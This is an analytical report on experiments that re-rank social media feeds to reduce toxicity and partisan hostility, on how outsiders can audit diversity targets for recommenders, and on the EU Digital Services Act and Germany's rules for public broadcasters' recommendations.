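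The study lasted six months, but the new feeds had run for less time than that by the last survey. The two Uprank Bridging versions had run for about four months. The other three had run for about three months on X and Reddit and less than that on Facebook. These periods are still far longer than the week that Piccardi and colleagues tested.

### Three feeds on Bluesky

Bluesky lets anyone build a feed and offer it to users. William Brady of Northwestern University and his colleagues used this feature to run the experiment in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, which appeared in Nature in May 2026. Reviewers assessed the design before the study began, which makes it harder for researchers to choose their analysis after seeing the results.

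About 2,000 Democrats and Republicans each used one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, another showed the newest posts first, and the third, called "diversified extremity", made the small group of users who post the most less prominent.

The engagement feed amplified political posts and moral outrage by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), a magazine article from the same university, gives 57.3% for political posts after the election. Both sources report an increase, but its exact size is unclear.

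The diversified feed contained fewer toxic, political and outraged posts than the engagement feed. Its users judged more accurately how acceptable others found toxic posts, and after the election they said they enjoyed Bluesky more. The feeds did not significantly change what people posted, liked or shared.

Sources differ on how the diversified feed reduced toxic posts. Kellogg Insight reports that it only reduced the influence of extreme users and wasn't programmed to moderate content. If so, demoting a few prolific accounts would be a simple way to reduce hostility without anyone having to judge what people write. But Northwestern University says the feed also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely, and the supplement to *Redesigning algorithms* refers to filtering by toxicity and constructiveness. If that's right, much of the fall in toxic posts was built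 into the ranking. The experiment can't separate the effect of demoting prolific users from that of demoting toxic posts.

The two university accounts also differ on how the engagement feed distorted users' perceptions. In one, users underestimated how *inappropriate* others found toxic posts, and in the other, how *acceptable*. The second version is more likely, because both accounts describe the finding as unexpected. Brady's explanation is that users saw other people arguing with those who wrote toxic posts and concluded that their network disapproved.

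The study offers little evidence about whether people would stay on Bluesky if it adopted the diversified feed. Participants had to keep their assigned feed, log in twice a day, and post, like, share or comment at least three times a week, so they would have kept using even a dull feed. The higher enjoyment ratings are more useful, though they come from Bluesky users, who lean left and had already chosen a platform whose default feed is chronological.

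### Can removing hostility harm people?

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), a University of Warwick working paper, tested hiding toxic content on Facebook, X and Reddit. A browser extension hid posts and comments if software estimated that at least a third of people would call them toxic. One control group saw everything, while another had a similar share of posts hidden at random.

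After six weeks, people with the toxicity filter had more symptoms of anxiety and depression, by 0.15 standard deviations. The share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding posts at random had no effect, so missing posts alone didn't cause the harm. The harm remained after twelve weeks and appeared both during the 2024 election campaign and in a second round in 2025.

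The researchers think the filter made people lonelier. A rude post by a friend still shows what the friend is doing and cares about, and hiding it removes some of that contact. The harm was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers, and close to zero for those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics more than friendships. Most of the toxic political posts with an identifiable leaning also came from the user's own side.

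This explanation is plausible but less certain than the main result, because the researchers added the loneliness questions only after most of the first round was over. The main result also comes from 664 people, fewer than half of those who enrolled, although the filter didn't affect who dropped out. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the version of Uprank Bridging that demoted toxic posts had no detectable effect on well-being. The questions differed between the two studies, but demoting posts rather than hiding them may also matter, because a user who keeps scrolling can still reach a demoted post.

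If the Warwick finding holds up, it is a clear case of mis-specification. A filter can remove toxic posts as intended and still make its users worse off, because the target leaves out their contact with other people. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues don't conclude that platforms should stop moderating, and they cite evidence that online hatred leads to offline violence. They suggest that platforms label toxic posts instead of hiding them, or treat posts by friends more leniently than those by influencers.

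### How do the studies compare?

| Study | Participants | Time with changed feeds | Change | Feelings about the parties | Other main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2020 | Facebook users | During the election campaign | Fewer posts from like-minded sources | No effect found | No effect on other political attitudes |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 on X | 7 days | Fewer or more hostile political posts | Opponents 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder | Less or more anger while scrolling |
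| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 on Facebook, X and Reddit | About 3 to 4 months by the last survey | Five new rankings | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees narrower | Slightly worse user experience |
| Brady and colleagues | 2,000 on Bluesky | 8 weeks | Three feeds | Not a main outcome | Fewer toxic posts and more enjoyment |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | 664 on Facebook, X and Reddit | 6 weeks | Toxic posts hidden | Studied separately | More anxiety and depression |

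The studies that changed the tone or content of posts affected how people felt about the parties, while changing the sources on Facebook didn't. This supports Piccardi and colleagues' view that hostile content matters more than who posts it. But Add News worked by adding sources, and the experiments took place in different years, so the pattern is only suggestive.

All the effects on feelings about the parties are small. Stray and colleagues cite a review of other attempts to reduce partisan hostility, such as conversations and educational exercises, which found an average improvement of 5.4 degrees. Most of those were single sessions whose effects may fade, whereas a platform can apply a ranking to everyone and keep it running. Even a one-degree improvement might therefore be worthwhile if it lasted and users didn't lose something more important.

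### None of these experiments tests for drift

To test for drift, researchers have to optimise the proxy, measure the aim independently, and give users and producers time to adapt. The experiments by Piccardi and colleagues and by Stray and colleagues handled independent measurement well. They ranked posts by what software detected in the text, then asked people to rate their feelings about the other party. A classifier that mistook bland posts for constructive ones could not have raised those ratings by itself.

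The experiments applied much less optimisation than a platform would. The classifiers stayed fixed, and nobody trained a recommender to raise their scores. Uprank Bridging reordered only about 50 posts at a time, which the platform had already selected. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest-scoring of 50 posts will average about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2. A platform that ranked its full pool by the same score would therefore select posts with higher scores, and at those levels the score may no longer measure what it did in the experiment.

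The two Uprank Bridging versions in the Challenge were supposed to include a classifier for *nuance*, meaning that a comment considers several points of view. In testing, it could tell a nuanced comment from another one 88% of the time, about as well as the classifiers for curiosity and reasoning. But the researchers found that it mostly responded to length, and removed it. A platform that kept it would have promoted long comments, and its users would soon have learned to write them.

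Producers had no reason to adapt in any of the experiments that used extensions. The roughly 7,000 people with new rankings were a negligible part of a newspaper's or politician's audience on Facebook, and nobody told producers that the ranking had changed. Viewers did have time to adjust, and Stray and colleagues argue that three months is usually enough. But much of the drift on YouTube and Facebook came from producers.

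Stray and colleagues expect a larger benefit if a whole platform adopted such a ranking, because journalists and politicians would write more constructive posts to reach their audiences. This could well happen, since BuzzFeed and others responded to Facebook's ranking in 2018. But the same incentive would reward people for imitating constructive posts. A campaign could open an attack on immigrants with a personal story and some compassionate words, avoid open insults, and score higher on several of the six constructive features. Add News would be harder to game with clever wording because it accepts posts only from approved outlets, but it would give great power to the organisations that rate those outlets.

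These experiments therefore show what a target does when it is first applied. This is useful because a target that does no good at first is unlikely to do any later. To find out whether the target remains a good one, researchers would need to run a feed with enough users to matter to producers and tell producers what it rewards. They could then check every month whether human ratings of the feed's top posts and survey responses from its users improved along with the classifier's scores.

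## Can outsiders check that a target is being met?

The company that runs a feed can check whether it is meeting its target more easily than anyone else can, but it has an interest in the result. A regulator or researcher first has to find out what the feed showed people, and every method of doing so leaves something out.

### Four ways to see a feed

*Test accounts*, also called sockpuppets, are accounts that researchers create and control with software. They show what a recommender offers a new user or an invented type of user, without the influence of a real person's habits. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit that used 120 test accounts on X during the 2024 American election. Right-leaning accounts gained the most from posts that X recommended from outside a user's network.

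A recommender learns from behaviour, so a test account that doesn't behave like a real user may get a feed that no real user sees. Some researchers therefore run accounts in pairs, with one copying a real user's behaviour and the other following recommendations at random. Comparing the two helps separate the recommender's influence from the user's. Test accounts also depend on the platform's cooperation. Audits of this kind multiplied on YouTube because its official interface for requesting data supported them, but the interface no longer does.

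With *data donation*, users download the records a service holds about them and pass them to researchers. These records can go back years and include activity on phones. But they often list what someone watched or liked and leave out what they scrolled past. In that case, researchers can measure the variety of what people chose but not the variety of what they were shown (exposure diversity).

*Browser extensions* record the feed itself, including posts a user ignores. But they generally miss phone apps, and the volunteers who install the extensions may not be typical users. In the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, 76.7% of participants leaned left.

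*Internal logs* can cover every user. In its own study of political amplification, Twitter randomly assigned about two million users to a chronological feed, far more than any outsider could recruit. Logs can also include the scores and weights used to produce each ranking. But the company decides what to record and share, and a log of recommendations may not show what appeared on users' screens, as with the news app that Park studied.

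### One feed, two verdicts

A good recording of a feed isn't enough to determine whether the feed is diverse. Efstratiou and colleagues reanalysed the Twitter audit data, matching each of the 188 right-leaning participants with a similar left-leaning one to correct the sample's political skew.

| | Chronological feed | Engagement feed |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency of each party's supporters to see the same accounts | 0.15 | 0.06 |
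| Concentration of exposure on a few accounts | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Participants who saw Elon Musk's account | 94 | 179 |

The engagement feed separated the parties less but gave a few accounts a much larger share of the exposure. An auditor could honestly call it more diverse or less diverse, depending on the measure.

The political labels were a further difficulty. The researchers classified an account by the politics of the participants who followed it, and used an 80% confidence level to decide whether it leaned left or right. Only about 10% of accounts got either label. Two participants from the same side were enough for a label, so an account whose wider following was evenly split, but which only two participants followed, had a 50% chance of being labeled partisan. The main results held under stricter and looser rules, but someone auditing a viewpoint target would still have no political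 label for most accounts in the feed.

Right-leaning accounts gained more visibility than others in the engagement feed, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for verification, posting style (including how agitating the posts were) and attention from Musk. An audit can therefore find an imbalance without showing that the recommender favours a party, and the remedy depends on what caused the imbalance.

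### What an audit of a diversity target needs

Suppose a newspaper promises that 30% of the political articles in each reader's feed will present a view the reader opposes. An auditor would need five things:

- **A definition.** The newspaper has to state how it decides what a reader opposes, and whether the promise covers one list or the whole app.
- **The target distribution.** The auditor needs the 30% figure, the period over which it applies, and any past changes to it.
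- **The labels and their error rates.** These should come from articles the feed actually showed, because ranking can select the classifier's mistakes.
- **Exposure logs.** They should record each article's position and whether it appeared on the reader's screen.
- **An independent measure of the aim.** If the newspaper wants readers to understand their opponents, the auditor could test whether they can explain an opposing argument fairly.

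The error rates can change the verdict. Let $m$ be the share of articles that the classifier flags, $s$ the share of genuine opposing articles it catches, and $f$ the share of other articles it flags by mistake. The true share of opposing articles, $q$, is then

$$q = \frac{m - f}{s - f}$$

If the newspaper reports a share of 30% and the classifier catches 90% of genuine articles, the true share depends on how many of the other articles the classifier wrongly flags. The true share is 25% (0.20 ÷ 0.80) if it wrongly flags 10% of them, and about 14% (0.10 ÷ 0.70) if it wrongly flags 20%.

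An auditor looking for displacement also needs a history of the ranking weights and launch decisions. X's published weights help with this, but the auditor can't use them to establish whether anyone's feed was balanced without a record of what each user saw.

### What the Digital Services Act offers

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives outsiders some of this evidence. DSA Observatory's *Reclaiming the Algorithm* calls it the EU's first legal basis for demanding accountability for how recommenders shape the information environment. The Act's strictest duties apply to "very large online platforms", which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These duties took effect for the largest platforms on 25 August 2023, according to *DSA*, a page by the campaign group epicenter.works about a briefing for the European Commission.

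The table sets out the main provisions on recommenders. Article 27 applies to online platforms generally, except those run by the smallest companies, and the other provisions apply to very large platforms.

| Article | What the platform must do | How it could help to check a diversity target |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Explain the main ranking parameters and any options for changing them | Shows whether diversity is a declared factor |
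| 34 | Assess systemic risks, including risks to elections, public debate and media pluralism | Shows whether the company treats narrow exposure as a risk |
| 35 | Reduce those risks, for example by adapting its recommender | May reveal a target and how the company tests it |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit at least once a year | Checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act |
| 38 | Offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling | Provides a second feed for comparison |
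| 40 | Give regulators and approved researchers access to data | Could provide exposure logs |

None of these articles requires a particular mix of viewpoints. An auditor can confirm that a company assessed a risk and acted on it, even if the company never stated a diversity target. Article 27 requires platforms to explain their most significant criteria and why those criteria matter, but not to disclose their numerical weights. A platform could therefore cut its diversity weight from 0.25 to 0.08, perhaps without changing its public explanation.

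Article 38 supports the method Efstratiou and colleagues call "counterfactual feeds", in which researchers compare two feeds for the same user at the same time. But the feed without profiling isn't a neutral standard, as the chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram showed. Meese and Herbertson criticise the Act for letting users choose only between a personalised system and opting out. Neither option provides a personalised feed with more viewpoints for someone who wants one.

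Article 40 is the most promising option for auditors because it could give them exposure logs, which they seldom have. But approved researchers have to connect their request to a systemic risk. A study of whether a platform hides small parties before an election should qualify, but a check of a company's general claim to offer "varied" entertainment probably wouldn't.

These rules for online platforms cover services that carry content supplied by their users. They generally do not cover a public broadcaster's library of its own programmes, so the broadcaster's duties for that library come mainly from national media law.

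### Germany's rules for public broadcasters

Germany's 16 states regulate broadcasting jointly by treaty. The current rules come from the *Siebter Staatsvertrag zur Änderung medienrechtlicher Staatsverträge* (2025), known as the Reform Treaty. They have been in force since 1 December 2025, according to Media Perspektiven's *Medienrechtliche Staatsverträge in der Fassung des Siebten Medienänderungsstaatsvertrages* (2025).

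Three of its provisions directly concern what ARD and ZDF recommend. The first level of their portals should make the full breadth of their remit noticeable, from culture to entertainment. They should present as wide a range of topics and opinions as possible in a balanced way. The first level should also recommend and link to material in other portals, and personalisation should give users direct access across portals.

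The treaty's word for these duties is *soll* ("should"), which in German law usually binds unless there is good reason for an exception. But the treaty sets no numerical threshold for any of them. The wording doesn't settle whether the full breadth is "noticeable" on a start page with 40 programmes, of which 36 are crime dramas and four cover the rest of the remit. It also leaves open whether each viewer's personalised page has to show this breadth, or only the portal as a whole.

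The treaty requires ARD, ZDF and the radio broadcaster Deutschlandradio to develop indicators that allow comparable reviews of their performance. The six criteria include use by the intended audiences, balance and variety of opinion, and effects on how people form opinions. The last criterion comes close to an independent measure of the aim, which most audits of recommenders lack.

A new Media Council of six independent experts evaluates these procedures and reports every two years. Broadcasters' boards elect four members and the heads of the state governments appoint two. If the council finds shortcomings, the broadcasters must consider them and discuss possible measures. In its next report, the council assesses any measures they have taken. The council started work on 14 April 2026 under Nathalie Wappler, the outgoing director of Swiss television, according to Bauhaus-Universität Weimar's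 *Medienrat nimmt unter Vorsitz von Nathalie Wappler seine Arbeit auf* (2026). Its first report could therefore come as late as 2028.

A viewer who is shown only crime dramas can complain, but can't base a legal claim on the treaty's duties on breadth, balance and cross-portal recommendations. Under the treaty, those duties serve only the public interest and give third parties no rights.

Outsiders have a right to comment, for at least six weeks, when a broadcaster plans a new online service or a substantial change to an existing one. The broadcaster's supervisory board must examine their comments. A change counts as substantial in particular if it alters the overall direction of the content or the intended audience. Lowering the diversity weight in a recommender would probably not qualify, so other goals could displace diversity without a consultation.

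Four organisations and a former member of ZDF's supervisory boards used this route in May 2026. D64's *Gemeinsame Stellungnahme zivilgesellschaftlicher Organisationen im Rahmen des Drei-Stufen-Tests* (2026) asked ZDF for user profiles that work across broadcasters, and for a common system of programme descriptions with a public standard and open interfaces. It also urged ZDF to learn from research on prosocial ranking, but didn't ask for an audit of its recommender. Open programme descriptions would still help auditors, because they could check the labels without waiting for ZDF to supply them.

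German law has separate rules for *media intermediaries*, services that connect users with other people's content. Since November 2020, these services have had to disclose the main criteria they use to select and arrange content, according to *Transparenz-FAQs für Medienintermediäre* (2025), a guide from the state media regulator LFK.

### What ZDF discloses

ZDF explains its recommenders through *model cards*, short documents that typically describe what a model is for, what data it uses and how well it performs. *Translating the Public Service Media Remit into Metrics and Algorithms* presents them as a way to be open about the data, algorithms and processing steps behind a recommendation, as well as the results.

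ZDF also runs a public website about its algorithms. According to Grün, it describes each use of recommendations, the algorithm involved, and measures ranging from click rates to ZDF's four public value metrics. The website is also meant to acknowledge weaknesses, and explains, for example, how ZDF tries to reduce its recommender's bias towards popular programmes.

Grün's 2023 presentation defines each of ZDF's public value metrics in a single line. This helps readers understand what ZDF is trying to do, but an auditor would also need target values, a reference mix and label error rates, which the presentation doesn't give. Grün also notes that the importance of each metric varies between uses and that ZDF keeps revising the set. Both practices are sensible, but outsiders would need a dated record of them to tell whether a score rose because the recommendations improved or because ZDF changed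 the metric.

Some of ZDF's figures are also hard to check from outside. Grün reports that ZDF automatically recommended 20% of its catalogue every day and that viewers used those recommendations. If the catalogue held 100,000 videos and each test account received 200 recommendations a day, outsiders would need at least 100 accounts to see the 20,000 videos recommended daily. Those accounts still wouldn't show what real viewers watched.

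Published studies of broadcasters' recommenders often depend on the broadcasters. Four ARD employees and a University of Klagenfurt researcher wrote the paper on ARD's two-week test (Hauck and colleagues). The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 11 BBC employees for its study, and the BBC was a project partner. These studies are informative, but they are not outside audits.

The institute found that even organisations committed to public value struggle to audit their recommenders beyond simple engagement metrics, and that they tell audiences little about where and how they use recommenders. It recommended that broadcasters share tools for measuring public service aims. If those tools were public, outsiders could apply the same measures to recorded feeds.

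### Would required metrics make targets hold?

The best argument for compulsory metrics is that voluntary ones are easy to abandon. If a publisher must report its diversity score and explain any drop, its engagement team can't repeatedly lower the score unnoticed. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* makes a broader case for regulation. It questions whether recommenders do what their makers claim, since they have to rely on proxies, and attributes many design choices to "often-perverse" economic incentives. It predicts that EU law will help break the resulting vicious circles.

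One objection to a legal requirement is that it gives companies a stronger reason to game the metric. A publisher could use coarser topic labels, fill a viewpoint quota with mislabeled articles, or put the required items at the bottom of the page. It could also show more varied feeds to accounts it suspects belong to auditors, much as Volkswagen's software reduced its diesel cars' emissions when it detected a test.

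Compulsory metrics would therefore probably reduce displacement but make proxy drift worse. A safer rule would require companies to keep exposure logs, labels and past weights, and let auditors choose what to measure. Auditors could pick a week after it had passed, draw a random sample from the logs and label it themselves. A company would find it harder to improve its score without improving the feed if it didn't know which week or labels the auditors would use. Companies could fairly object that they need to know the standard in advance, so regulators should publish the definition and the target but not the sample.

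Political control is a more serious concern than gaming. A government that decides the correct balance of opinion in the news could use that standard to pressure journalists. The German treaty reduces this danger by letting the broadcasters develop the indicators and by protecting the Media Council from instructions. But broadcasters that write their own indicators can choose ones they already meet. Requiring comparable indicators helps only partly, because the broadcasters being compared also develop the indicators.

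### A right to constructive optimization

*A Right to Constructive Optimization* (Naudts, Helberger and colleagues, 2025) argues that people have a legitimate interest, as democratic citizens and not only as consumers, in how very large platforms optimise what they see. It starts from the idea that these platforms perform a public function. It then draws on the philosopher Iris Marion Young to argue that recommenders should promote self-determination and self-development, under conditions of inclusivity, political equality, reasonableness and publicity.

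The proposal developed from a book chapter, *Toward Constructive Optimisation* (2024), which asked what normative standards optimisation should meet. The 2025 article criticises how the Digital Services Act regulates recommenders and offers the right as both an alternative standard and a way to interpret existing legal initiatives. For example, a regulator could use the right to argue that a feed without profiling isn't enough if every personalised option serves the platform's interests.

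The German treaty sets aims for breadth and balance but gives individuals no right to enforce them. The proposed right would do more for individuals, although it covers very large platforms rather than broadcasters. It would be harder to audit, because there is no obvious unit for measuring self-development. A platform might count the new topics a user explores, but a user who jumps between twenty subjects may develop less than one who studies a single subject in depth.

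Meese and Herbertson present their planned survey of public value as a practical way to implement the right. An auditor could compare a recommender's choices with the public's ratings. But the survey would estimate what groups value, and the right belongs to each person. If someone's idea of self-development is to learn the cello and ignore politics for a year, a recommender that respects it may have to show them less of what other citizens consider important.
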